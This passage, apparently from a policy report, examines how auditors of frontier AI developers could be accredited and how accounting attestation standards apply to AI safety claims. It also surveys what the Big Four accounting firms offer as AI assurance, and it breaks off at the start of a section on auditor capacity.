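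The levels do not specify who is competent to audit at each one. To address this, Brundage and colleagues recommend that the AI evaluation community establish a tiered accreditation programme with "specialty endorsements". An organisation might be endorsed for cybersecurity but not for biology, so its accreditation would not cover work it cannot do. They also want cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors, in either direction, and standard terms of engagement to stop developers from shopping for a lenient auditor. Separately, they propose that donors, insurers and AI companies pay for published assessments of the quality of audits and auditors.

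The proposal has a wide range of contributors, who do not necessarily endorse all of it. They include staff from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which might want accreditation themselves. Staff from these organizations know the work first-hand but also have an interest in how the rules are designed.

### Who could accredit frontier auditors

National accreditation bodies have the most experience in this work. They already assess certification bodies, watch their auditors at work and can withdraw recognition, and they have arrangements for recognising one another's decisions across borders. But they are short of AI expertise. BMTA noted that UKAS had six applicants waiting while it was still working out what its own assessors needed to know about AI management. Judging whether a firm can test for biological risk would be much harder than assessing AI management.

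An alternative is an overseer modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 after a series of accounting scandals. The PCAOB registers the firms that audit companies listed in the US, sets standards for them, inspects their work and can fine or bar them. Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar nonprofit "auditor of auditors", whose standards would need final government approval and which could revoke an auditor's accreditation. The main advantage over ordinary accreditation is that the overseer's decisions are binding. A firm that the PCAOB bars cannot audit listed companies, whereas a certification body that loses its accreditation can still issue certificates.

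Because there are only a dozen or so frontier developers, an AI overseer could perhaps inspect every audit every year instead of a sample. But removing an auditor would be much more disruptive in a market with three than in one with hundreds. The overseer would also need legislation, which accreditation does not, and would have to recruit from the same small pool of experts as the auditors it inspected. The FRONTIER Act would give a similar role to a federal official, at least for the IVOs that assess very large developers.

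The AI industry could set up its own accrediting body, as Visa, Mastercard and other card companies did when they founded a council that writes security standards and qualifies assessors. OpenAI complies with the council's main standard, PCI DSS, for parts of ChatGPT that handle payments. The card companies have good reason to be strict, because mistakes by the shops and processors that follow their rules could damage their networks. AI developers would have much less reason, because they would be setting rules for their own auditors. The standards that signatories of the White House accord have promised to develop together have the same weakness.

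Membership groups such as the AI Evaluator Forum, which brings together organisations that evaluate AI models, have the opposite strengths to the national bodies. Their members know what makes a good capability test, and they could agree on minimum standards without waiting for a legislature. But they would be vouching for themselves and their colleagues, and might set entry requirements that favoured existing members over new competitors. Such peer review is not unusual, and the final draft of 42006 allows for "peer assessment" as well as accreditation (ISO/IEC, 2025). Peer review by these groups would be more convincing if they let outsiders take part in decisions and published their reasons.

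The most practical arrangement in the near term may be for evaluators to write the technical criteria and for a national accreditation body to check whether firms meet them. This would use the evaluators' expertise without letting them decide on their own membership, and it would fit the kind of additional scheme that IAF describes. Stopping unaccredited firms from auditing would still require a law.

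### Credentials for individuals

Individuals can also earn qualifications. ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, offers a certificate called Advanced in AI Audit to people who already hold an established audit qualification. TRECCERT, a company that certifies professionals, offers a Lead Auditor certificate for 42001. It says this is the first 42001 scheme that ANAB has accredited under ISO/IEC 17024, the standard for bodies that certify individuals.

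Certificates in auditing AI management systems help to show that an accountant or security auditor has learned something about AI. Under ISO/IEC 42006, certification bodies are expected to rely partly on recognised qualifications to show that an auditor is competent. But these certificates cover much the same ground as ISO/IEC 42001, so they have the same gap on dangerous capabilities and the protection of model weights. ISO/IEC 42006 also allows for the fact that one person may not have all the necessary skills. A law that required every frontier auditor to hold a particular certificate could therefore exclude good capability testers without making the team any more competent.

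Competition among the companies that sell training and examinations could also lower standards, because candidates generally prefer a cheaper and easier route to the same job title. An employer or developer that only needs a certificate on file has little reason to pay for a harder one. If laws required "certified" auditors without specifying the examination, the easiest certificate might well become the most common. Accreditation under 17024 slows this decline because an outside body checks that the examination is fair and consistent, but it does not ensure that the syllabus covers what matters for frontier AI.

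The November 2025 announcement *BSI first to gain UKAS and RvA accreditation to certify ISO/IEC 42001* warns of a possible "wild west" of unaccredited providers advertising AI audits. BSI sells accredited audits and would benefit from a rule against unaccredited ones, but the concern is plausible because a customer who sees only the certificate can't easily tell how much work went into the audit.

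## Why attestation standards make AI safety opinions hard to sign

An accountant asked for an opinion on a developer's frontier AI framework has no published standard to audit against equivalent to the one used by bodies that certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001. The profession's rules require the accountant to address this problem before accepting the work.

In the US, those rules come from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed attestation changes* describes them as layers. AT-C 105 applies to every attestation engagement. AT-C 205 adds the rules for an examination, which gives reasonable assurance, and other sections cover particular subjects, such as compliance with laws. The journal also reports that the AICPA based AT-C 105 and 205 on the IAASB's ISAE 3000, so the American and international conditions are much alike. An examination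 gives the same level of assurance as a financial statement audit, which is a high level to offer on AI safety.

### What the accountant must establish first

Someone has to take responsibility for whatever the accountant reports on. For an AI safety opinion, that is the developer's management, which can simply acknowledge its responsibility in writing.

ISAE 3000 also requires an appropriate subject, meaning one that people can identify and measure consistently. "The developer's release decisions in 2028" would probably qualify, but "the safety of the developer's models" probably would not, because it could refer to almost anything from rude answers to bioweapons.

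The accountant must expect to obtain enough evidence to support a conclusion. The Illinois General Assembly gave auditors access to everything reasonably necessary but let developers restrict note-taking, copying and the removal of materials. Under ISAE 3000, the partner in charge must ensure that the firm keeps documentation supporting its conclusion, which would be hard if the accountant could read a test log but not write down what it contained. One solution might be to keep the working papers in a locked room at the developer's offices. An accountant who expects a client's restrictions to prevent any conclusion must normally turn the work down.

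Some of the evidence an auditor needs may never have been recorded. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, argues that oversight begins too late without records made at the time. If nobody recorded which version of a model the testers used in March, an auditor who arrives in December may be unable to find out.

The team must be competent as a whole, and the partner in charge must know enough about the subject to accept responsibility for the conclusion. Specialists can help, but the accountant has to check their competence and objectivity, understand their field well enough to follow the work, and decide whether it is good enough. Accountants already do this with the engineers and scientists they use on sustainability reports, according to the Journal of Accountancy. But the partner has less basis for judging a biologist's estimate of how much a model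 would help an attacker, because biologists often lack the kind of agreed method that engineers usually have for measuring a factory's emissions.

Finally, the engagement needs a rational purpose. The IAASB tells accountants to consider who chose the criteria, what the report will leave out, and whether the client wants to use the accountant's name inappropriately. A developer that mainly wanted a Big Four firm's name attached to a safety claim would raise the last concern.

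If a condition is missing and the client cannot fix it, the accountant must not accept the work as an assurance engagement unless the law requires the accountant to do so. This exception probably would not apply in Illinois, where the law requires developers to hire an auditor but does not require any firm to accept the work. Even where the exception applies, the accountant may not claim to have followed ISAE 3000.

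An accountant also can't easily escape the standards by leaving them out of the report. According to PCAOB's *AT Section 101*, an older American standard, readers may still infer that a report is an attestation if it otherwise looks like one.

### The tests for suitable criteria

Most of the difficulty comes from the remaining condition, that the criteria must be suitable and available. The IAASB sets five tests of suitability. The American standards have four, which a Journal of Accountancy article on an earlier version of the standards listed as objectivity, measurability, completeness and relevance.

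| ISAE 3000 | AT-C 105 | What the test requires |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Relevance | The criteria suit the subject and produce information that helps the report's users make decisions |
| Completeness | Completeness | The criteria leave out nothing that could reasonably be expected to affect those decisions |
| Reliability | Measurability | Different practitioners would get reasonably consistent results in similar circumstances |
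| Neutrality | Objectivity | The criteria are free from bias |
| Understandability | No separate test | The users can understand the resulting information |

An accountant can use qualitative criteria if others would apply them in much the same way, but the IAASB rules out vague descriptions of expectations. It also notes that two sets of suitable criteria can give different answers about the same thing. For example, a company could measure customer satisfaction by the number of complaints it resolved or the number of customers who came back. Readers therefore have to know which criteria the accountant used.

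This is why the criteria must be available to the report's users. A published framework meets that condition, but the public cannot see a confidential annex that sets the thresholds for each dangerous capability. An accountant can restrict a report to people who have seen the annex, but that is hard to reconcile with Illinois's requirement that the developer publish the report, though the developer may redact sensitive parts.

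ICAEW, the accountants' institute for England and Wales, suggests that accountants test criteria taken from a law or regulation by asking whether two materially different accounts of the same facts could both count as "properly prepared". If they could, ICAEW says the rule is probably too vague to use on its own.

### Three claims put to the tests

Suppose a developer released a model on 2 April 2028 and wants an accountant to examine three claims about it. The table shows how well each claim, as written, meets the attestation standards.

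| Test | "We ran the evaluations our framework lists before release" | "We substantially complied with our framework" | "Our mitigations make the model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Completeness | Fails until the claim identifies the model version and test settings | Depends on what the framework leaves out | Fails, because it does not specify whose benefits count or over what period |
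| Reliability or measurability | Passes once the developer defines "release" | Fails wherever the commitments are vague, and "substantially" needs a definition | Fails |
| Neutrality or objectivity | Passes if the developer fixed the list before testing | Doubtful if the developer interprets its own promises after the event | Fails if the developer chooses the values and probabilities |
| Understandability | Passes | Doubtful | Fails, because readers would weigh benefits and risks differently |

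The claim about evaluations is nearly ready to sign. An auditor can compare the framework's list with the test logs, and a second auditor would almost always reach the same result. The developer still has to settle whether "release" includes use by its own staff, and whether it tested the version that customers received. It might, for instance, have continued training the model for two weeks after the tests. Better wording would be: "Between 1 and 20 March 2028, we completed the seven evaluations in section 4 of our framework (version 3), using the settings in Annex A, on the model version that we first offered to customers on 2 April." The auditor's report should state that the opinion does not cover whether those were the right seven evaluations.

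The compliance claim needs more work because auditors must judge how serious each failure is. Suppose a developer kept 38 of the 40 commitments in its framework but skipped a test for biological capabilities and released the model without its safety committee's approval. One auditor might call this substantial compliance, while another might think the two failures outweighed the 38 kept commitments. Accountants deal with this problem through materiality, which depends on whether a lapse could affect the decisions of the report's users. They have long practice in applying it to financial audits, where they often start from a percentage of profit, but they have no such starting point for a missed safety test.

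Vague commitments are a separate problem. If a developer's framework commits it to security for model weights "proportionate to the risk", the developer could claim to have kept that commitment whether its security was weak or excellent. ICAEW's remedy for a vague law is a "basis of preparation", a document in which management explains how it applied the law to the company and why. The accountant's opinion then refers to both the law and the document. The same approach should work for a framework. The document could define "proportionate" security as, for example, a limit of 30 people with access to the weights and approval by two of them for every copy. It could also list lapses that always count as material, including any missed test before a release.

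The developer could then claim: "During 2028 we complied, in all material respects, with the 36 commitments listed in Annex B, as interpreted there." The annex would also name the four commitments that were too vague to include. An accountant could probably sign an opinion on this claim, though readers would want to look closely at the four excluded commitments.

The claim about benefits and catastrophic risk follows the benchmark in the FRONTIER Act, which the U.S. House of Representatives has not passed. The bill calls for considering the probability and magnitude of both. Suppose two competent teams agree that a model brings benefits worth $20 billion a year, and that the only catastrophe worth considering would do $1 trillion of damage. One team puts the chance of the catastrophe at 1% a year, for an expected loss of $10 billion, and concludes that the benefits are greater. The other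 puts it at 4%, for an expected loss of $40 billion, and concludes the opposite. The expected loss equals the benefits at 2%, and tests of the safeguards are unlikely to settle whether the true figure is above or below that, because nobody has a record of similar catastrophes to compare with. In practice, the teams would probably disagree about the benefits as well.

If Congress passed the bill, practitioners would presume the benchmark suitable under ISAE 3000, as they do other criteria set by law, unless something indicated otherwise. Two competent teams reaching opposite conclusions from the same evidence would be a strong indication that the benchmark is unsuitable.

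Rewording this claim to make it easy to sign would change its meaning. The developer could instead say: "We estimated the model's benefits and catastrophic risk by the method in Annex C, using the inputs listed there, and the estimated benefits were greater." An accountant could check whether the developer followed the method, where the inputs came from and whether the arithmetic was right. But the developer could get the answer it wanted by choosing a tiny probability of catastrophe. It would be better for the government to prescribe the method, which the bill would allow because it calls for regulations that set minimum requirements for assessments.

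These problems arise only for practitioners who follow attestation standards. The bill does not require an IVO to follow them, so a specialist organisation could give an opinion on the benchmark where an accountant would have to refuse. That would not resolve the disagreement between the two teams.

### Can a framework supply its own criteria?

A good reply to much of this is that the developer's framework is itself a list of criteria, so the accountant only has to compare what the company promised with what it did. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights reasons similarly when it calls the Illinois audit modest.

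The standards partly support this reply. ISAE 3000 allows criteria designed for a single engagement. ICAEW's examples include an internal code of conduct, the number of times a committee should meet in a year, and a company's own criteria for managing business risk. A framework is therefore not disqualified because the developer wrote it. The claim about evaluations shows that a clear commitment can work well.

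But a company's own criteria are not presumed suitable, so the accountant has to test them, and many frameworks would fail in places. The promise that a developer "may" consult outsiders is one example. A promise to "run all the evaluations we consider appropriate" would be more deceptive, because a developer that considered none appropriate could run none and still comply. A clean opinion on that promise would be literally accurate but would mislead most readers, and under ISAE 3000 specially designed criteria are unsuitable if they result in a misleading report.

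A developer could also relax its framework during the period being audited. If it missed a threshold in May 2028 and loosened that threshold in June, a statement that it complied "with our framework" in 2028 would hide the change. Illinois makes such changes harder to conceal by requiring developers to publish and justify material changes within 30 days. The auditor should still report on each version of the framework for the period when it was in force.

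Developers have an incentive to write vague commitments, because these may be left out of the audit, whereas precise ones are easy to audit and therefore easier to fail. Listing the excluded commitments in the report would weaken this incentive, because customers and regulators could see which ones nobody had been able to check. The list would also partly serve the purpose of the clause in Michigan's bill that required auditors to point out unclear parts of a developer's protocol.

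### What an accountant can offer when the criteria are weak

Accountants could fall back on agreed-upon procedures, which spare them from deciding what "substantially complied" means. But the client then helps to choose the checks, whereas in an assurance engagement the accountant decides what to check and has to investigate further if something looks wrong.

Agreed-upon procedures would probably not satisfy the Illinois law by themselves. The law requires the auditor to describe whether the developer substantially complied, assess its internal controls in detail and certify the results. Agreed-upon procedures produce a list of factual findings, with no conclusion about compliance. Such a list might be enough for the White House accord, which does not specify what kind of report the outsider must produce.

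Limited assurance doesn't solve this problem. Criteria that are unsuitable for reasonable assurance are also unsuitable for limited assurance, because the accountant would do less work but still apply the same vague criteria. The IAASB also does not accept a lack of evidence as a reason to switch from reasonable to limited assurance partway through an engagement. Limited assurance is useful when the criteria are clear and the users do not need, or will not pay for, a full examination.

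A narrower scope is more promising. If suitable criteria exist for only one part of a subject, ISAE 3000 lets the accountant report on that part alone and explain what the report leaves out. An accountant could, for example, examine access to model weights, the timing of evaluations and the approval of releases, and leave the adequacy of the safeguards to someone else. But a developer may offer only the parts it does well. The IAASB tells accountants to consider whether the chosen part will meet users' needs, and whether the company has more important activities with worse results that go unreported.

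American accountants have another option for developers that have never checked their own compliance. CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA’s New Direct Examination Engagements Standard Uses a Practitioner’s Expertise* (2020) describes an engagement in which the accountant does the measuring. The accountant still needs suitable criteria, and can't use this option for subjects that have their own section in the AICPA's standards, such as compliance with laws and regulations. An audit of compliance with the Illinois statute would probably fall under that section, though a voluntary audit of a framework might not.

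The most complete remedy is for a recognised body to write the criteria. ISAE 3000 presumes that criteria are suitable if they meet users' needs and come from recognised experts who followed a transparent process. An accountant could start from that presumption if an expert body published a draft, invited comments and explained its decisions. But if the companies in the White House accord wrote their safety standards in private, the accountant would have to test those standards as if a single developer had written them.

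### How SOC 2 made security opinions routine

Accountants have already faced a similar problem with information security. A company that stores its data with a cloud provider wants to know whether the provider protects it, but the claim "our systems are secure" would fail most of the tests above. Accountants instead carry out a SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls) examination, which assesses the provider's controls against published criteria.

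AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020) sets out those criteria, which include risk assessment, access to systems, the monitoring of controls and the approval of changes. Each criterion has "points of focus" that help the company and the accountant apply it, but the company and the accountant need not address every point. In a type 1 engagement the accountant assesses the design of the controls. In a type 2 engagement the accountant also tests whether the controls worked over a period, and describes the tests and results.

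An AICPA committee wrote the criteria for SOC 2 engagements after consulting the public, including on a draft dated September 2016 (IAS Plus, 2017). Under AT-C 105, the criteria automatically count as suitable because the AICPA's governing council designated the committee. The accountant therefore does not have to show separately that they are suitable.

SOC 2 also offers a way to handle a company's own promises. The provider's objectives include the commitments it makes to customers in contracts and public statements, and the AICPA sets the criteria for assessing the controls behind those commitments. A frontier AI version could take its commitments from the developer's framework and its criteria from a recognised body. One criterion might be that the developer tests each model for dangerous capabilities before release, using methods that an independent specialist has judged capable of revealing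 them.

The existing criteria would help with part of a safety audit, such as checking the controls on who can copy model weights. They do not cover dangerous capabilities, and accountants generally do not use them to report on compliance with laws or contracts.

Published criteria can also guarantee very little. SOC 2's availability criteria set no minimum level of performance, so a provider that promises its customers very little can still get a good report. A frontier developer with a weak framework could get a good report in the same way. Once SOC 2 reports became routine, some firms began to compete on speed. The Journal of Accountancy reports that accountants worry that firms promising "fast and easy" SOC work may be sacrificing quality and objectivity.

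SOC 2 also works partly because of its criteria and partly because customers ask for the reports, which gives providers a reason to pay for them. Demand for frontier safety reports would come largely from laws and voluntary commitments, at least at first, and a company that buys a report only to satisfy a rule has less reason to want a thorough one.

### What "generally accepted auditing standards" could mean

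Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". American accountants usually shorten "generally accepted auditing standards" to GAAS. The New York accountants' society (NYSSCPA) uses the term for financial audits and deals with attestation separately.

If the legislature meant GAAS in this sense, it chose standards designed for auditing financial statements. The GAAS rules on confirming a client's bank balance do not help an auditor decide whether a biological test took place. Internationally, the IAASB states explicitly that its standards for financial audits do not apply to other assurance engagements, though accountants may use them for guidance. An AI auditor could borrow the general principles, such as careful planning, independence and sufficient evidence, but would have to ignore most of the detail.

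The phrase could also mean the profession's attestation standards. These fit the task much better, and an accounting firm would probably follow them whatever the law meant. But under this reading, if a developer's framework was too vague to supply suitable criteria, the accountant would have to refuse the audit that the law requires the developer to buy. The developer might then turn to an auditor that felt free to ignore those standards.

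The phrase could also refer to whatever methods become generally accepted for auditing AI developers. The rest of the clause gives this reading some support, since it requires experience with specialists in frontier model safety and does not mention an accountancy licence. The legislature apparently did not mean to reserve the work for accountants. But hardly any methods for auditing AI developers are generally accepted yet.

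A nonprofit that tests models could follow ISAE 3000, which is open to competent practitioners who are not accountants. But its staff would need to follow ethical rules at least as demanding as the accounting profession's, on matters such as gifts, loans, family ties and recent work for the client. The organisation would also need a quality control system for accepting clients, assigning staff and monitoring its own work. A group of fifteen could do this, but it would take time away from testing, and the rules on recent employment could be a problem for researchers who recently worked for the developer.

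The nonprofit could instead publish its own method and argue that it reflects best practice. That would be cheaper, and the method might well be better at finding dangerous capabilities. But the nonprofit would have to be careful about what it called the result. AICPA's *Statements on Standards for Attestation Engagements* (2016) notes that state accountancy laws use "attest" in different ways. In Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier*, Danielle Supkis Cheek of the software company Caseware says her company uses "evaluation report" because "assurance" is a regulated word in many cases.

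The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights wants the Illinois agency to issue guidance. The agency could remove much of the uncertainty if it used that guidance to specify which standards are acceptable for accountants and for other auditors.

### What the standard-setters are doing

The accounting profession wants this work, at least in general terms. CPA Canada and the AICPA published a joint paper on AI assurance in July 2025 (CPA Canada, *Accountants play a critical role in building trust in AI*, 2025). Accounting Today's *Accountants well positioned to meet growing demand for AI assurance* quotes the paper's conclusion that accountants should help to shape the criteria. Both organisations represent accountants and have an interest in bringing them new business, but by concluding this they also concede that the criteria are unfinished.

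Practitioners describe the same gap. Supkis Cheek refers to "scope negotiation", in which the AI company has to decide which risks it is trying to control before anyone can choose criteria. Richard Jackson of EY says that auditors look to outside frameworks such as ISO/IEC 42001 and the US government's AI Risk Management Framework, but have to supplement them. ICAEW similarly considers the information security standard ISO/IEC 27001 unsuitable for assurance until someone turns it into control objectives specific to the company. These comments concern ordinary business uses of AI and IT, and criteria for catastrophic risk would need more supplementing.

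The AICPA's *Summary of comments on proposed SSAEs on attest and sustainability* (2026) reports that its draft revisions of AT-C 105 and 205 had drawn 23 responses by the end of June 2026. The new subject sections in the drafts cover sustainability reports, not AI. Sustainability assurance already has a large market. Of the S&P 500 companies that reported sustainability information for 2023, 73% had outside assurance on at least some of it. Only a dozen or so companies develop frontier models, so their demand alone is unlikely to make AI a higher priority for the AICPA.

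As of December 2026, the AICPA, the IAASB and ICAEW do not appear to have issued criteria for frontier AI safety. If the AICPA adopts its revised standards as proposed, they will apply to engagements that begin on or after 15 June 2029. Accountants who take on the first Illinois audits in 2028 will therefore probably work under the current standards, and will have to find or write suitable criteria themselves.

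## What accounting firms have offered, signed and declined

The four largest accounting firms all now sell what they call AI assurance. Most of what they have announced is advice, testing or reports on a client's controls, aimed mainly at businesses that use AI. None has announced a signed opinion on how a frontier developer manages catastrophic risk, or announced turning down a request for one, so any account of their reasons for not providing one is partly guesswork.

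### The plans of June 2025

Deloitte, EY and PwC planned to start selling AI assurance, Kissin (2025) reported in *Big Four firms race to develop audits for AI products* in the Financial Times. The services would assess whether AI systems, such as those used in self-driving cars and cancer detection, work as intended. The firms hoped to repeat their success in selling assurance on companies' environmental and social reporting, and to win this work before start-ups did.

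Pragasen Morgan, EY's technology risk leader in the UK, was more cautious. He said that AI assurance could take time to develop, particularly because an accounting firm could face large liabilities if a product it had assured did not work as expected. He added that models change over time and do not always react the same way to the same situation. He said that neither EY nor any other Big Four firm was ready to give "complete assurance" over an AI model "just yet".

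Morgan's statement rules out less than it seems to. The profession's standards require at most reasonable assurance, not complete assurance. An accountant can also report on a company's controls over a model without promising how the model will behave. The firms have since advertised a good deal of such work.

### What each firm has launched

PwC (2025) launched "Assurance for AI" in the US the day after the Financial Times report. It includes an independent view of a system's robustness and fairness, but also comparisons with leading practice, which any consultant could provide. In July, PwC UK (2025) made a more specific offer of "formal independent assurance" over a client's AI controls, under the standards of bodies such as the IAASB. It described this as distinct from its existing advice and testing. IAASB standards allow both limited and reasonable assurance, and PwC UK did not specify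 which it would give.

PwC's American firm also sells an "AI Risk Report" prepared under AICPA standards, according to PwC's *Building trust in your AI systems*. Those standards cover examinations, reviews and agreed-upon procedures, so a buyer can't tell the level of assurance from that alone. PwC calls the report independent assurance, which suggests an examination or a review.

Suppose a bank uses a chatbot to answer questions about mortgages. The bank tests it on 200 questions every week and takes it offline if more than 5% of the answers are wrong. An accountant checks the records for a sample of weeks and concludes that these controls worked. This opinion on the controls would still be correct if the chatbot misled a customer the next day. A frontier developer could buy a similar opinion on, for example, its procedure for approving releases.

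PwC Canada began certifying companies against ISO/IEC 42001 in February 2026, according to Consulting.ca's *PwC Canada launches new AI governance certification solution* (2026). PwC Canada certifies companies and does not accredit certifiers, although the outlet calls this an accreditation service. A certificate is not an opinion under the accounting profession's assurance standards.

KPMG's American firm announced AI assurance services in September 2025. *KPMG Boosts AI Trust Services with New AI Assurance Offerings* (Bramwell, 2025) lists risk assessments, tests of models and formal attestation against "defined standards or frameworks". The examples given are SOC (reports on a service provider's controls), FedRAMP (the US government's security programme for cloud services), SWIFT (the network that banks use to send payment instructions) and HITRUST (a framework for information security).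 None of these would help much in assessing a model's dangerous capabilities.

KPMG's *What does it mean to “assure AI” in finance?* (2026) argues that "the auditor of the future" will need to give assurance over AI systems that help produce a company's financial information, as well as over the reported numbers. This is a natural extension of a financial audit, but very different from assessing catastrophic risk.

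In August 2026 KPMG announced that one of its own AI agents, aIQ Capture, had earned a certificate as a customer of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells certification, audits and insurance (KPMG, 2026). The agent went through more than 900 technical tests and was certified against AIUC-1, AIUC's standard for AI agents. An AIUC co-founder spoke of "opening the door to a broader assurance relationship" with KPMG, but the announcement does not describe any opinion that KPMG has signed on someone else's AI.

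EY (2026) announced new AI assurance services in April 2026, alongside AI agents for its own auditors. The services cover diagnostics and governance, according to The Paypers' *EY launches agentic AI in audit across global and MENA markets*. EY's *Assurance Services* page also promotes a readiness assessment to find gaps in governance and controls before a client starts using an AI system. EY also offers SOC reports, other attestation work and ISO certification, but EY's *Assuring AI* presents these as general services for showing customers that a company's controls work.

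Deloitte (2026) expanded its services in August 2026. It helps clients set up AI governance, validate models and redesign controls, and mentions SOC reports and certifications among its areas of expertise. In a separate announcement about its audit software, Deloitte says its AI Assurance offering includes services to "assess and advise on governance" as clients prepare for independent evaluations, so despite the name, that part of the offering is preparation for an audit.

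The table sorts these offerings by the kind of work involved.

| Firm | Advice, testing and readiness reviews | Agreed-upon procedures | Limited assurance | Reasonable assurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PwC | Governance reviews and tests of AI tools | None advertised | Possible, but PwC does not state the level | Possible, but PwC does not state the level |
| KPMG | Risk assessments and model validation | None advertised | None advertised | SOC reports on controls |
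| EY | Diagnostics, governance and readiness | None advertised | None advertised | SOC reports on controls |
| Deloitte | Governance, model validation and readiness | None advertised | None advertised | SOC reports on controls |

(SOC reports appear under reasonable assurance because accountants normally produce them through examinations. EY and KPMG also advertise other attestation work without stating its level.)

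### Whether anyone has signed an opinion

None of the four firms publishes an example of a signed opinion on an AI system or names a client that has received one. They may well have signed some, since engagement letters are private and many assurance reports go only to the client and its customers. A firm could also have carried out agreed-upon procedures for a frontier developer without announcing it.

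A frontier developer would want people to know about a favourable opinion on its catastrophic-risk governance. Anthropic announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, which covers a less contentious subject. It is therefore likely that no large accounting firm has yet signed a favourable governance opinion. An unfavourable one may exist, since a developer that commissioned it voluntarily could keep it private.

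The profession has come closer with AI agents. Desai describes a joint offering from the AICPA and AIUC that combines a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 certification and repeats the technical tests every quarter. Quarterly retesting makes sense because, as Morgan points out, models change. But the tests cover particular agents, so someone else would still have to check whether the underlying model's developer followed its frontier AI framework.

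### Reasons on the record

A firm that sells assurance has reason to talk up demand and keep quiet about its own weaknesses. It may also prefer to blame missing standards, especially if it hopes to help write them. The reasons given publicly may therefore not be the ones that decide whether a partner accepts a client.

The best-documented obstacle is a lack of well-defined criteria. *AI assessments* (2025), a paper that EY wrote with the Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA) and the International Federation of Accountants (IFAC), lists insufficiently defined criteria among the main problems with current assessments. According to the paper, words such as "fairness" and "trustworthiness" are ambiguous without further definition, and vague criteria can make assurance difficult to provide. The paper is about AI in general, but frontier AI frameworks also often lack the suitable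 criteria that attestation requires.

**Changing models.** EY's paper also supports Morgan here. It says that a model's results can drift, which makes an assessment outdated, and that variation in its outputs makes the assessment hard to reproduce. KPMG similarly says that models "learn, adapt" and are often opaque even to their designers. This is a good reason to avoid an opinion on how a model will behave next year, but a weaker reason to avoid governance audits, because updating a model in April doesn't change whether a safety committee approved a release in March.

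**Liability.** Morgan named liability as a reason, but he was speaking about AI products in general, a year before Illinois passed its law. EY's later paper does not list liability among the challenges, though perhaps a paper promoting assessments to policymakers would be unlikely to dwell on it. The firms have not said publicly how large a claim they fear or whether they could insure against it. Kissin reports that some insurers have started covering losses from malfunctioning AI tools, such as customer service chatbots, but that does not show whether they would cover an auditor who failed to notice that a safety test had been skipped.

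*The risks and rewards of AI*, a commentary by the law firm RPC, reports ICAEW's view that independent assurance over other companies' AI products may be difficult in such a young market, and that audit firms need to know where the product developer's responsibilities end. ICAEW was discussing the AI tools that accountants use in their own audits, but a firm auditing a frontier developer would probably also want to know where the developer's responsibilities end.

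### Reasons that are mostly inferred

**Lack of expertise.** EY and its co-authors say that assessments need people who understand both AI and assessment procedures, and they ask policymakers to help train more of them. This concern is about the market as a whole, and the firms do not report a shortage of their own. PwC, for example, says that its teams combine "deep technical knowledge" of AI with audit experience.

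That claim leaves some doubt about frontier work, because PwC UK lists machine learning, generative AI and natural language processing, but not biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. Homewood and colleagues also rated the Big Four low on AI expertise. The firms could hire or subcontract specialists, so a shortage of expertise might delay an engagement without ruling it out.

The Big Four hope their reputations in financial auditing will help them sell AI assurance. A firm that approved a developer's controls shortly before a catastrophe could damage its reputation with clients that have nothing to do with AI. This is a plausible reason for caution, but the firms have not publicly given it as a reason to decline frontier work.

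A recent case shows that the concern is realistic. *When AI gets it wrong* (2025), an article by the law firm Kingsley Napley, describes a report that Deloitte Australia drafted for a government department with the help of generative AI. The report contained fabricated quotations and citations, and Deloitte gave a partial refund and suffered reputational damage. The case concerns careless use of AI, though, and does not show how Deloitte decides which AI companies to audit.

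EY's paper says that unclear rules on conflicts of interest weaken current assessments. The idea that such conflicts keep the firms away from frontier developers is an inference. *Big Four weighing up new AI audit offerings* (2025), from the trade publication Consultancy.uk, notes that the firms have been criticized for selling both accounting and advice to the same clients, and that they have many partnerships with large AI providers.

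The firms advertise some of these partnerships. KPMG's AI Trust services use technology from Microsoft and other companies, and EY has built Microsoft technology into its new audit tools. Microsoft also develops its own AI models. Deloitte works with "leading technology providers and hyperscalers" (companies that run very large cloud data centres) to build controls into AI products.

An accounting firm's conflict of interest depends on its relationship with the developer. A firm that already audits the developer's accounts risks losing an important client, though it can often do other assurance work for that client. A firm that helped write the developer's framework would be checking its own work. A firm that earns money by helping businesses adopt the developer's models benefits from the developer's success, even if it owns no shares in the developer. The Illinois ban on financial interests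 might or might not cover such a partnership.

With only four firms of this size, such ties could leave a developer with few or no auditors to choose from. If one firm had helped write the developer's framework, another resold its models and a third was advising it on a planned merger, only the fourth would be free of these ties, and it might not want the work. The firms may also have a commercial reason to decline audits. There are few frontier developers to audit, but thousands of businesses might pay for help using their models. A firm could reasonably decide that the consulting was worth more, though none has said so.

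### Evidence that the firms would do the work

In WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill*, Scott Wisor, policy director of the Secure AI Project, which backed the Illinois bill, said it was broadly expected that developers could use the Big Four. He also said they might turn to members of the AI Evaluator Forum, such as METR and Transluce. The head of the Chamber of Progress, a trade group that lists Google among its partners, complained to WIRED about "untested auditors". Both men had a position on the bill to defend, and neither was speaking for an accounting firm.

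EY has shown interest in the White House accord. Two days after the signing, it published *From Artificial Intelligence to Super Intelligence* (Depa, Vanvaria and colleagues, 2026), on how businesses can build trust in AI through controls, independent assurance and board oversight. In November it published advice for boards, *What boards need to know about the White House Accord* (Smith, Link and colleagues, 2026). These articles are evidence that EY sees a market, but only weak evidence that it would audit one of the six companies, because publishing advice costs little and carries much less risk than signing an opinion.

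Audits under the EU's Digital Services Act are stronger evidence, because large accounting firms have signed them. The Act requires the biggest online platforms and search engines to hire independent auditors every year to assess whether they comply with its rules. One rule requires them to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as harm to elections, which is not much easier to define than many promises in a frontier AI framework. EY's paper cites the Act as an example of assessing the governance and controls around an AI system. These firms will therefore sometimes sign audits that cover novel subjects and broad legal duties. But accountants auditing the platforms do not have to vouch for a company's precautions against a biological attack, where a mistake could lead to much larger claims.

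## How many people and organisations can do the work

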